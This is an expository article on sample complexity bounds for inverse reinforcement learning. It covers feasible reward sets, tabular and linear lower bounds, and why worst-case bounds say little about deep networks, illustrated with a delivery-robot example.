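# What worst-case bounds for inverse reinforcement learning imply for learning human rewards at scale

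## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a sample bound says

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The idea of IRL goes back to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it.

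People can often demonstrate a task more easily than they can specify a reward for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004) use highway driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. Although both researchers could drive, they did not believe they could write down the weights for these factors. A reward inferred from driving might supply those weights. It might also help explain the driver's choices, or guide a machine on roads where nobody has given a demonstration.

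### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer's door. It can cross a courtyard or follow the street, and either route takes one step. A human operator steers it by remote control for several weeks and takes the street every time. Researchers call such a person the expert, whether or not they act well.

The formal model is a Markov decision process without a reward, written (S, A, p, H). S is the set of states: depot, courtyard, street and door. A is the set of actions. At the depot the robot can enter the courtyard or the street, and everywhere else it can only carry on. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance doesn't depend on anything earlier. H is the horizon, the number of steps in one episode. Here it is four, with one step at the depot, one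 on a route and two at the door.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Once someone adds a reward r(s, a), every policy has a value, the total reward it collects on average over an episode:

V^π(r) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ].

A policy is optimal for r if no other policy has a higher value. Some papers use episodes that never end and multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, to keep the sum finite. To keep the robot example simple, suppose the depot and the door give zero reward, a step in the courtyard gives reward x, and a step on the street gives reward y, with x and y both between −1 and 1.

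A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as "depot, enter the street; street, carry on; door; door". In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define the inference problem as finding a reward close to the one behind an expert's policy, given n demonstrations from that policy and the decision process, whose transition probabilities may be unknown. The problem also needs an assumption about how the policy depends on the reward. The oldest such assumption is expert optimality, which holds that the expert's behaviour maximises the reward.

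### Many rewards explain the same trips

Under expert optimality, if an operator always takes the street, we can infer only that y ≥ x. She may like the street (y = 1, x = 0), dislike the courtyard (y = 0, x = −1), or care about neither (y = x = 0), in which case every route is optimal.

The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal:

R = { r : V^{π_E}(r) = max over π of V^π(r) },

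where π_E is the expert's policy. For the robot, the possible rewards (x, y) fill a square and the feasible set is the half of it where y ≥ x. If the operator never varies, one demonstration is enough to find that half, and a thousand more cut nothing off it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 paper with the general point: even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

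*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons why behaviour can fail to identify a reward. First, a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any data. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, changes its units but not the choices it favours. Third, the expert may never have faced a choice that would distinguish two substantively different rewards. Amin and Singh regard the difference in units as superficial, like counting in dollars or cents. The third problem is the serious one, and the one that better data can remove.

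The feasible set depends on the model of the expert. A soft-optimal expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. Suppose the operator takes the street on 80% of trips and β = 1. Then y − x = ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and the half-square shrinks to a line segment. We can infer the size of this difference from how often she lapses, which we couldn't do if she behaved perfectly. We still can't infer the level of x and y, because adding the same amount to both doesn't change her choices.

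*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for soft-optimal experts in general, the data determine the reward only up to changes in states the expert never visits and up to "potential shaping". Shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. A robot that gains 0.3 on entering the courtyard and loses 0.3 on leaving has the same total reward for the trip as it would without shaping.

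Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption of a single good expert. They give each demonstrator a declared limit on how far from optimal they may fall, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Suppose a second operator picks routes by tossing a coin and is known to lose at most 0.2 per trip on average. A coin toss loses half the gap between the routes on average, so the gap is at most 0.4. The first operator's trips already exclude negative values of y − x, so y − x lies between 0 and 0.4, and the half-square becomes a band along the diagonal. The all-zero reward lies on the diagonal, so it is still allowed. Kim and colleagues likewise find that constant rewards remain in their sets unless they add another criterion.

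### What the inferred reward is for

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the use. The least demanding goal is imitation: act as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard. Abbeel and Ng achieve it without recovering the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, w·φ(s), which makes the value of a policy w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. If a learned policy π̃ matches the expert's totals to within ε, then

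|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

for every weight vector of length at most 1, and so for the true one, whatever it is. A robot that takes the street as often as the operator did earns what she earned under any x and y.

A second goal is to recover a reward for use in the same environment, for instance to train a new policy from scratch. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when ambiguity is harmless: any two rewards that produce the same data must also produce the same answer in the application. For planning in an unchanged environment, most of the data sources they study pass this test. However, their result for optimal experts requires the expert to take each optimal action at least some of the time. Under that condition, an operator who never enters the courtyard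 reveals that y > x, which rules out the all-zero reward. Without it, the all-zero reward remains feasible, so a learner may return it and the planner may send the robot through the courtyard.

The most demanding goal is to learn a reward that works in other environments. Suppose roadworks double the time on the street. With y = −0.2 and x = −0.9, the street now gives a total reward of −0.4 and is still the better route. With y = −0.6 and x = −0.9, it gives −1.2, and the robot should switch to the courtyard. Both rewards fit all of the first operator's trips. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat the choice between such rewards as a decision under ambiguity. A designer can pick any feasible reward, guard against the worst one, or average over a bounded part of the feasible set, which is the option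 Lazzati and Metelli favour. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state as well as the present one, the kinds of data covered so far leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities change.

The remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. If the operator still takes the street during the roadworks, then 2y ≥ x, which cuts the square a second time. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who could choose the transition probabilities freely could find the reward to accuracy ε, apart from its units, with a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. They call this level of control unrealistic. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward recovered from at least two experts transfers to any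 dynamics if the dynamics they acted under differ enough. For a single expert, its condition covers only local changes in the dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which dynamics to show the expert next, and obtain a guarantee whose rate does not depend on how many dynamics they can choose from.

### Reading a sample bound

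A typical sample complexity result guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε after n samples. The probability is over the random draw of the samples. If many teams each collected n samples and ran the algorithm, at most a fraction δ of them would have an error above ε.

A "sample" may be a demonstration, a question to the expert, a transition of the environment or a human comparison, so the unit needs checking in every paper. The table gives three of this section's results. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) use a generative model, a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, in any order.

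| Result | One sample is | Known beforehand | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | one demonstration | features and transition probabilities | value lost relative to the expert |
| Amin and Singh | one environment, with the expert's whole policy in it | transition probabilities, which the learner chooses | largest gap between rewards, after rescaling to run from 0 to 1 |
| Metelli and colleagues | one query to the simulator | the expert's policy, in the main theorems | distance between the true and estimated feasible sets |

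The main theorems of Metelli and colleagues assume the expert's policy is known, so their n counts environment transitions and includes no human data. An appendix covers the case where the policy is unknown and each query also returns an expert action, even in states the expert would never visit.

Abbeel and Ng's bound is short enough to work through. It is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

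demonstrations. Give the robot two features, "in the courtyard" and "on the street", with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Total discounted reward can then reach 10 in size, and ε = 1 is a tolerance of a tenth of that. The formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations. Halving δ raises the figure to about 2,030, while halving ε raises it to about 7,000. Yet a single trip shows everything there is to know about an operator who never varies. The formula has to cover erratic experts in random environments too, and it gives the same number for all of them.

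Error can also be measured in several ways. Metelli and colleagues compare sets. They take the distance from each reward in the true feasible set to the nearest reward in the estimated set, do the same in the other direction, and keep the largest distance. The distance between two rewards is their largest disagreement at any state, action and step. A user may care more about the value lost by planning with the wrong reward. If the true values are y = −0.2 and x = −0.9, and the learner estimates x as −0.3, the reward is off by 0.6, but the robot still takes the right route and loses no value. Metelli and colleagues also show that a reward error of ε limits the lost value to the order of Hε. Because their target is the feasible set, reducing the error to zero would recover the half-square of robot rewards, but not which reward in it is the operator's.

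An upper bound on sample complexity shows that some algorithm succeeds on every problem in a class with n samples. A lower bound shows that for every algorithm the class contains a problem on which it needs at least n. The minimax sample complexity is the quantity between them:

n*(ε, δ) = min over algorithms of max over problems of the samples needed.

When the two bounds nearly meet, as they do for the tabular problems of the next section, a better algorithm cannot much improve the worst case over the whole class, though it may need far fewer samples on a particular problem. Suppose the courtyard has a gate, and the learner must find out whether it is open on 50% or 51% of days. This takes on the order of 10,000 observations, but one is enough if the gate is known to be either always open or always shut. The minimax sample size for a class containing both problems is at least what the harder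 one requires.

The bound therefore depends heavily on how the class of problems is defined. Metelli and colleagues allow every problem with a given number of states, actions and steps, and assume nothing that links one state to another; such problems are called tabular. Their open questions include an analysis that adapts to the difficulty of the individual problem. Abbeel and Ng assume a reward built from k known features, and the number of states does not appear in their bound.

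### Comparisons as the other source of data

People can also judge behaviour without producing it. In a pairwise comparison a person sees two trips and picks the better one. The usual model of the answer is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds of preferring one option equal the difference in their rewards. With G for the total reward of a trip,

P(trip 2 preferred to trip 1) = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

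where β again sets how sharply the person discriminates and β = 1 gives the plain form. If the street trip is worth −0.2 and the courtyard trip −0.9, a person with β = 1 prefers the street about 67% of the time. This is the soft-optimal operator's formula, applied to whole trips. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the noise is what reveals how much better one trip is, since a person who never erred would reveal only the order. They add that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Bounds for this kind of data count comparisons, so their n is in a different unit from a number of demonstrations.

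### The question and three answers to it

Most of the exact results on sample complexity concern problems small enough that their states and actions can be listed, but people inferring human rewards at scale will use deep networks on problems too large for that. Views differ on what the proofs imply for this use. One view is that they imply little, because they describe the hardest problems in classes far broader than the problems networks are applied to in practice. Another is that bounds assuming some structure, such as a modest number of features, still apply wherever that structure exists. A third is that the number of samples matters less than having the right model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, because more demonstrations do not remove the errors a wrong model produces.

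## What the tabular worst-case bounds prove

Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound for estimating the feasible reward set of a tabular problem with S states, A actions and H steps, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. The learner can query a generative model and already knows the expert's policy. It doesn't know where actions lead. Take any algorithm that estimates the set to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. On some problem in the class, the expected number of queries it makes is at least

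(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5).

The bound holds when δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12, and the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. If they are the same at every step, the learner can pool its queries across steps, so the H³ in the bound becomes H² and the constant becomes 1/512.

A learner who knows the policy still needs samples, because the same behaviour rules out different rewards in different environments. Suppose the robot's operator always takes the street. If the courtyard usually ends at a locked gate, she may be avoiding the gate, and could like the courtyard itself better than the street. If both routes reach the door equally reliably, her choice rules out that preference. The learner uses its queries to find out about the courtyard and the gate, and learns nothing new about the operator from them.

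The dependence on the environment can be written out exactly. A reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − c_h(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′. V_h(s) is the value of following the expert from state s at step h. The penalty c_h(s, a) is zero for actions the expert plays and can be any non-negative number for the others. The transition probabilities multiply V_{h+1}, which can be as large as the number of steps left, so an error in them matters more early in the episode. From this Metelli and colleagues derive a limit on how far the estimated set can be from the true one:

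distance ≤ 2 · max over (s, a, h) of (H − h + 1) · ‖p_h(· | s, a) − p̂_h(· | s, a)‖₁,

where p̂ is the estimate of p and ‖·‖₁ adds up the errors over all next states.

The distance is the one described in the previous section. It is strict because it covers every reward in the set, however contrived, and counts a state the expert would almost never reach as much as the depot.

### Two families of hard problems

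The two terms in the bracket come from two separate constructions.

The ln(1/δ) term comes from a hidden action. From a certain state, every action leads with probability ½ each to one of two final states, where the episode stays until it ends. One action that the expert never plays may be an exception, reaching the first final state with probability ½ + η. The learner doesn't know whether there is an exception or, if there is, at which state, action and step it occurs.

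If η = 0.025, eight steps remain, and the reward per step is −1 in the first final state and +1 in the second, the exceptional action reduces later reward by 8 × 0.025 × 2 = 0.4. The expert is then right to avoid it even if its immediate reward is 1 and that of her own action is only 0.6. If there is no exception, every feasible reward must give her action at least as much as the alternative. The nearest such reward gives 0.8 to both, a change of 0.2 for each action. The feasible sets of the two environments are therefore 0.2 apart, and a learner that must be accurate to 0.1 has to determine which environment it is in.

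Metelli and colleagues use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits how reliably two similar distributions can be told apart. At δ = 1/32, it takes at least 416 queries to distinguish a probability of 0.525 from 0.5. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the construction can hide the exception in any of 96 states, under any of 3 actions and at any of 10 steps. Checking all 2,880 places takes about 1.2 million queries. In general, the shift to detect is of order ε/H, so each place takes about H²/ε² · ln(1/δ) queries. The number of places is of order SAH, so the total is of order H³SA/ε² · ln(1/δ) queries.

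The S term comes from a hidden pattern. The expert's action leads to each of m possible next states with equal probability, where m is about half of S. Every other action makes half of those states more likely by a factor of 1 + η and the other half less likely by a factor of 1 − η. The learner has to work out which half is which for each action. At least 2^(m/5) patterns differ enough to matter, so identifying the right one takes information proportional to m, and a single query supplies at most order η². Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing which of many sources produced some data, then implies that the learner needs on the order of S · H²/ε² queries for each place, and H³S²A/ε² in total.

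This extra factor of S arises because the learner must cover every reward in the set. For one fixed reward, the learner would need only the average value of the next state, which is a single number however many next states there are. But whatever the pattern of small shifts is, the feasible set contains a reward that assigns −1 to the states an action makes more likely and +1 to the rest, so the effects of the shifts all add up in the same direction. Earlier analyses compared the two sets only at a fixed pair of reference rewards, and Metelli and colleagues note that the upper bounds from those analyses grow with S, not S².

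The same kind of construction appears in reward-free exploration, where an algorithm explores an environment first and only later receives the reward it must plan for. The lower bound for that problem, of order H²SA/ε² · (H ln(1/δ) + S), is very close to the one for IRL. The hard cases in both problems are hard because the algorithm must learn the environment accurately enough for any reward, not because of anything difficult about a person.

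### The bound in numbers

For S = 100, A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, H³SA/ε² is 320 million, and dividing by 1,024 gives 312,500. Multiplying this by the bracketed term, 1.73 + 20 = 21.73, gives a lower bound of about 6.8 million transitions. The table changes one quantity at a time and shows what the hidden-action construction contributes.

| Change to the example | Full formula, millions of transitions | Hidden-action term alone, millions |
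|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 0.54 |
| 200 states instead of 100 | 26.1 | 1.08 |
| ε = 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 27.2 | 2.17 |
| 40 steps instead of 20 | 54.3 | 4.33 |
| δ = 1/64 instead of 1/32 | 6.9 | 0.65 |
| Same transition probabilities at every step | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Doubling the number of states nearly quadruples the full figure, because S appears once outside the bracket and once inside it. Requiring higher confidence raises the figure much less. With 100 states, the δ term in the bracket would equal the S term only at a δ of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The growth with S² is the reason to look for structure that can replace the number of states in the bound, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) does for linear problems.

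The 6.8 million is only what the formula gives at 20 steps, not a proven bound, because Metelli and colleagues prove the S term in a separate theorem that requires S ≥ 16 and H ≥ 131. The constant in that theorem, 1/5120, also doesn't follow from the preceding line of the proof in the April 2023 preprint. That line supports a constant several hundred times smaller, though the smaller constant wouldn't change how the bound grows with S, A, H and ε. The theorem for the hidden action covers 20 steps. Its stated constant gives 0.54 million, and the 1.2 million worked out above comes from a less rounded step in the same proof.

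For the upper bound, Metelli and colleagues analyse uniform sampling, about the simplest algorithm possible. In each round it queries every combination of state, action and step once, which is 8,000 queries in the example. It then updates its estimates of the transition probabilities and their remaining uncertainty. It stops when the largest uncertainty, expressed as an error in the reward, falls below ε. The number of queries grows as H³SA/ε² · (ln(1/δ) + S), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound, so in the worst case choosing queries more cleverly can't improve the rate of growth by more than those factors.

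The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors, but their values can be far apart. In the example, the formula for uniform sampling guarantees success after about 3.1 trillion queries, roughly 460,000 times the lower bound. The two results establish how the number of queries scales, but they are a poor guide to how many a particular problem would need.

### Transitions and expert actions

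The theorem assumes the expert's policy is known, so all 6.8 million samples are transitions of the environment. If the environment is a computer simulation, collecting them takes only computer time.

In the appendix by Metelli and colleagues, where the expert's policy is unknown, each query also returns an action from the expert. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state at a given step, one answer for each state-step pair is enough. In the example, that is SH = 2,000 answers, or 100 if her choices don't depend on the step.

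An expert who varies her actions takes more samples to learn from. Under expert optimality, two actions that she sometimes plays in the same state must be equally good. Suppose the robot's operator takes the courtyard on one trip in a hundred. The feasible set then shrinks from the half-square y ≥ x to the diagonal y = x, just as it would if she took the courtyard on one trip in two. A learner that misses her rare trips gets the set badly wrong, because it still includes the reward y = 1, x = −1, which is a full unit from the nearest point on the diagonal.

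Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that the expert plays every action she ever uses with probability at least π_min, a number the learner knows. Even with the transition probabilities known, the learner then needs at least

SH · ln(1/δ) / (8 ln(1/(1 − π_min)))

expert actions. For the example this is about 8,200 if π_min = 0.1 and about 86,000 if π_min = 0.01. As π_min approaches zero the requirement becomes infinite, and the problem can't be learned. The accuracy ε doesn't appear, because the learner only has to find out whether the expert ever plays an action. Uniform sampling again matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

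On these formulas, then, the learner needs far fewer samples from the human than from the environment, 8,200 against 6.8 million. The human samples are also unusual, because the learner must be able to put the expert in any state at any step and see what she does. Collecting them depends more on access to a simulator than on the number of samples. The count also depends heavily on the assumption that the expert is exactly optimal. A real operator's one trip through the courtyard may have been a mistake, but under this model it can only imply that she is indifferent between the routes.

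*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies how to estimate the set of rewards compatible with the behaviour of an optimal expert and additional sub-optimal experts, given known limits on how badly the additional experts perform. It finds that this takes more samples than estimating rewards from the optimal expert alone. Uniform sampling is still minimax optimal when the additional experts perform close enough to the optimal one.

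### An earlier bound of order S log S

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a bound for a narrower task. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits them with the first lower bound for IRL. Their learner knows the optimal policy and has to find one reward that makes it optimal. There are two actions, future reward is discounted, and the reward depends only on the state. The optimal action must beat the other by at least β in every state, with rewards scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1.

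They construct a list of S environments in which each one's reward fails in all the others. The learner sees one trajectory of m steps and must identify which environment produced it. If m is below a number of order S log S, any method is wrong at least half the time. For 100 states, their formula gives about 47 steps. This is far fewer than the millions above because picking one item from a list of 100 is much easier than locating a whole set of rewards to within 0.1. Also, the margin in this construction shrinks as S grows, and is about 0.0007 for 100 states.

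In Komanduru and Honorio's proof, m is the length of a trajectory, but Metelli and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the number of trajectories.

Komanduru and Honorio also ran five IRL methods on a simulated problem with seven states and seven actions. All five succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near a related lower bound, and did better only with many more samples. This is consistent with the theorem but adds little to it, because the failure of five methods doesn't show that every method must fail. The results also suggest that these methods need far more samples than the bound requires.

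### When a restriction makes the feasible set jump

Komanduru and Honorio's rewards depend only on the state, as do Abbeel and Ng's and the delivery robot's. Metelli and colleagues show that this restriction can make estimation harder, even though it leaves fewer rewards to consider.

Suppose the operator always turns left at a fork. Turning right leads to the front door or the back door with equal probability. Turning left leads to the front door with probability 0.501 in one version of the problem and 0.499 in another. The reward at the fork is the same whichever way she turns, so only the doors can explain her choice. She must like the front door at least as much as the back door in the 0.501 version, and the back door at least as much as the front door in the 0.499 version. A reward of 1 for the front door and −1 for the back door is feasible in the first version, and the nearest feasible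 reward in the second gives both doors zero. The two sets of feasible rewards are one unit apart, and they stay that far apart if the probabilities are 0.50001 and 0.49999.

This wouldn't happen if the reward could depend on the action. A bonus of 0.002 for turning left would then explain her choice in the 0.499 version, and the set would barely change.

Two other common restrictions have similar effects. If the reward for an action has to be the same at every step of the episode, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can move the set of compatible rewards by at least ¼. If the expert's action has to be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin, a small change can leave the set empty. Suppose the episode has 100 steps left, and the expert's action reaches a good final state with probability 0.51, while the alternative reaches it with probability 0.5. A margin of 4 is then possible,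 with 2 from the immediate rewards and 2 from the later ones. If both probabilities are 0.5, the later rewards cancel and the margin can't exceed 2, so no reward gives a margin of 4.

The analysis of uniform sampling relies on a link between the error in the transition probabilities and the error in the set, and that link fails in these examples. The examples also imply that for state-only rewards no fixed number of queries guarantees an error below ½ on every problem, because the two versions of the fork can be made arbitrarily hard to tell apart. Metelli and colleagues don't work out which restrictions are safe in general.

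How much the jump matters again depends on how the reward is used. Suppose the true probability is 0.501 and the learner gets the doors the wrong way round. A planner using that reward at the same fork turns right and loses 0.002. A robot using it to choose a door directly goes to the wrong one and loses 2.

### What the theorem leaves open

Metelli and colleagues prove their lower bound for errors in the reward and leave lower bounds for errors in value to future work. As the fork shows, a large reward error need not cause a large loss, so the theorem doesn't imply that acting well requires 6.8 million transitions.

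The case without a generative model is also open. A learner that only observes whole episodes can't guarantee a small error in every state, since some states may be almost impossible to reach, so it would need a different measure of distance. Later papers also estimate something other than the feasible set itself. *Offline Inverse RL* starts from a fixed dataset and estimates one set that lies inside the feasible set and another that contains it. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) estimates the mapping from values and penalties to rewards that produces the feasible set, given by the formula near the start of this section.

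The analysis is also worst-case over all tabular problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, theorists can often describe the difficulty of an individual problem by how much better the best action is than the others. That gap depends on the reward, which is unknown in IRL. Metelli and colleagues list finding a replacement as an open problem, so there is no general way yet to say how much easier a given environment is than the worst case.

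The guarantee covers the complete set of feasible rewards, whereas the IRL algorithms in use return one reward, chosen by a rule such as maximum margin or maximum entropy. Metelli and colleagues ask how accuracy about the set relates to accuracy about the chosen reward, but they do not answer the question. There is reason to expect the two to differ, because the extra factor of S in the hidden-pattern construction comes from a reward fitted to the unknown pattern, and a selection rule might never choose that reward.

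## The case that these bounds say little about deep networks

Lazzati and colleagues object that tabular bounds grow with the number of states, and that they concern the feasible reward set, which no program can output in full. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) shows that worst-case bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning poorly predict how deep networks perform. Its experiments give the learner its reward, so applying the finding to IRL is an inference, and the weakest step in the sceptical argument.

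### Counting states in text

A learner that assumes no link between states has to sample every one of them. Lazzati and colleagues note that this is feasible in small problems, but many of the tasks people want IRL for, such as driving a car or flying a helicopter, have very large or continuous state spaces. They don't work out a figure for text, but the calculation is short. Suppose a state is a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of such texts is

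50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹,

while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Images are no better. A greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades has more than 10¹⁶⁹⁹² possible values.

When a person writes text, the transitions are already known, since adding a word to a text gives a longer text. The main lower bound of Metelli and colleagues counts only queries about unknown transitions, so it requires no queries here. But a tabular learner would still have to ask the person what she would write after every possible text. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish that she would never produce, and the tabular measure of error gives them the same weight as the rest.

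In a tabular problem, two texts that differ by a comma are as unrelated as any other two. People use networks because they expect what a network learns in one state to help in others. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) gives the example of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road. An agent that learns to avoid cars in one lane can use the lesson in every other lane, but a tabular analysis treats those situations as separate.

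So far this is only an objection to tabular bounds. A theorist could answer it by assuming some structure that links the states.

### Structure that leaves out the expert

The standard first assumption is a linear Markov decision process. Each state and action has a list of d known features φ(s, a), and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_h and p_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(s′),

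with θ_h and μ_h unknown. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this is enough to replace the number of states in the bounds with d. Theorem 3.2 of *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* shows that it isn't enough for learning the feasible set. In the worst case the learner still needs a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states.

A one-step problem is enough for the proof. Suppose the robot's operator works from 1,000 depots and chooses between a street and a courtyard at each one. The only feature equals 1 for the street and 0 for the courtyard. A linear reward therefore gives the street the same value θ, between −1 and 1, at every depot, and gives the courtyard zero.

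If she takes the street everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If she takes the courtyard at one depot, the other 999 choices imply that θ is at least 0 and the exception implies that it is at most 0, so the only feasible reward is zero everywhere. The two feasible sets are one unit apart, but a learner that has asked at 999 depots and heard "street" each time can't tell which is correct. Even a learner that chooses depots at random and may be wrong 5% of the time has to ask at 900 depots on average.

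These conditions are easy for the learner, which can question the operator at any depot and always gets the same answer there. The learner still fails because, as Lazzati and colleagues explain, linearity gives structure to the transitions and the reward but not to the expert's policy. Once we know what the street is worth at the first depot, we know what it is worth at the seven-hundredth, but we still don't know which route the operator takes there, because an operator who is indifferent between the routes may take any of them.

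The dependence on the number of states disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy. Theorem 3.3 of *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* gives an algorithm that explores the environment for at most about

H⁵d/ε² · (d + ln(1/δ))

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 features, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the expression comes to about 43 billion. That is a lot of episodes, but the figure is the same for 100 states as for 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

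Knowing the expert's policy here means knowing it in every state she reaches, apart from a set she has no chance of visiting. For text, that means knowing what the person would write next after anything she might have written so far. A network trained to imitate her could approximate this, but a policy that is right in 999 states out of 1,000 can still give the wrong feasible set. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* calls the feasible set "unstable" for this reason, and concludes that recovering it exactly requires the exact policy almost everywhere.

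The sceptic concludes that this problem lies with the target. Lazzati and colleagues call the feasible set "a mere theoretical tool" because it contains infinitely many rewards and no algorithm can list them. The depot example suggests a further reason, inferred from the theorem. A real operator with 1,000 depots would almost certainly make an exception at one or more of them, and the exact answer would then be the zero reward. A learner that gave this answer would have learned nothing useful about her. A learner that concluded θ = 1 would be off by a full unit, but under that reward her exception loses her only a thousandth of a unit per trip on average. Lazzati and colleagues propose measuring this loss instead.

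### How worst-case bounds fared on games

Hard cases may also be rare. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested this for ordinary reinforcement learning with BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 tasks from popular benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. All are deterministic and last between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers used a program to list every state of every task, which let them compute the bounds exactly. They also ran two common deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

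The table compares five bounds with PPO's results. The correlation and median error cover only the tasks that PPO solved. The last column shows how often each bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds, using the best possible cut-off. Always guessing success would be right 61% of the time.

| Bound | What it depends on | Rank correlation with PPO's sample count | Median factor of error | Correct predictions |
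|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | all possible sequences of actions | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Strategic exploration | states × actions × steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Covering length | how long random play takes to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Effective planning window | how many steps ahead the learner must consider rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | search depth needed before random play is informative | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

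The bound that multiplies the numbers of states, actions and steps is the most similar to the bounds for IRL. Half of its estimates are within a factor of 20, but it ranks tasks by difficulty almost as badly as the worst-case bound does, so it isn't much use for predicting which tasks will be hard for a network.

The worst case is a task in which only one sequence of actions earns reward, so the learner may have to try nearly every sequence. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, with three actions, the formula gives more than 10²⁵ steps of play, but PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million.

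Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan explain the difference with a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, finishes the episode m times with random play after each sequence, and averages the total rewards. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence. With H steps and A actions, this takes H²Aᵏm steps of play, or equivalently H² times A to the power k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the algorithm works. For the Freeway task it is at most 10.2, which gives about 184 million steps. This is still over a hundred times too many, but about 10¹⁷ times smaller than the worst-case figure.

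The effective horizon tends to be short in these games because random play often shows which action is best. In 104 of the 155 tasks, a player can play optimally by always picking the action with the best average result if all later actions are random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues extended the work to random environments in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023). They changed the 155 tasks so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action under random play, and then looks a few steps ahead. It solved 69 tasks, against 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. Its sample counts had a rank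 correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with only 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's.

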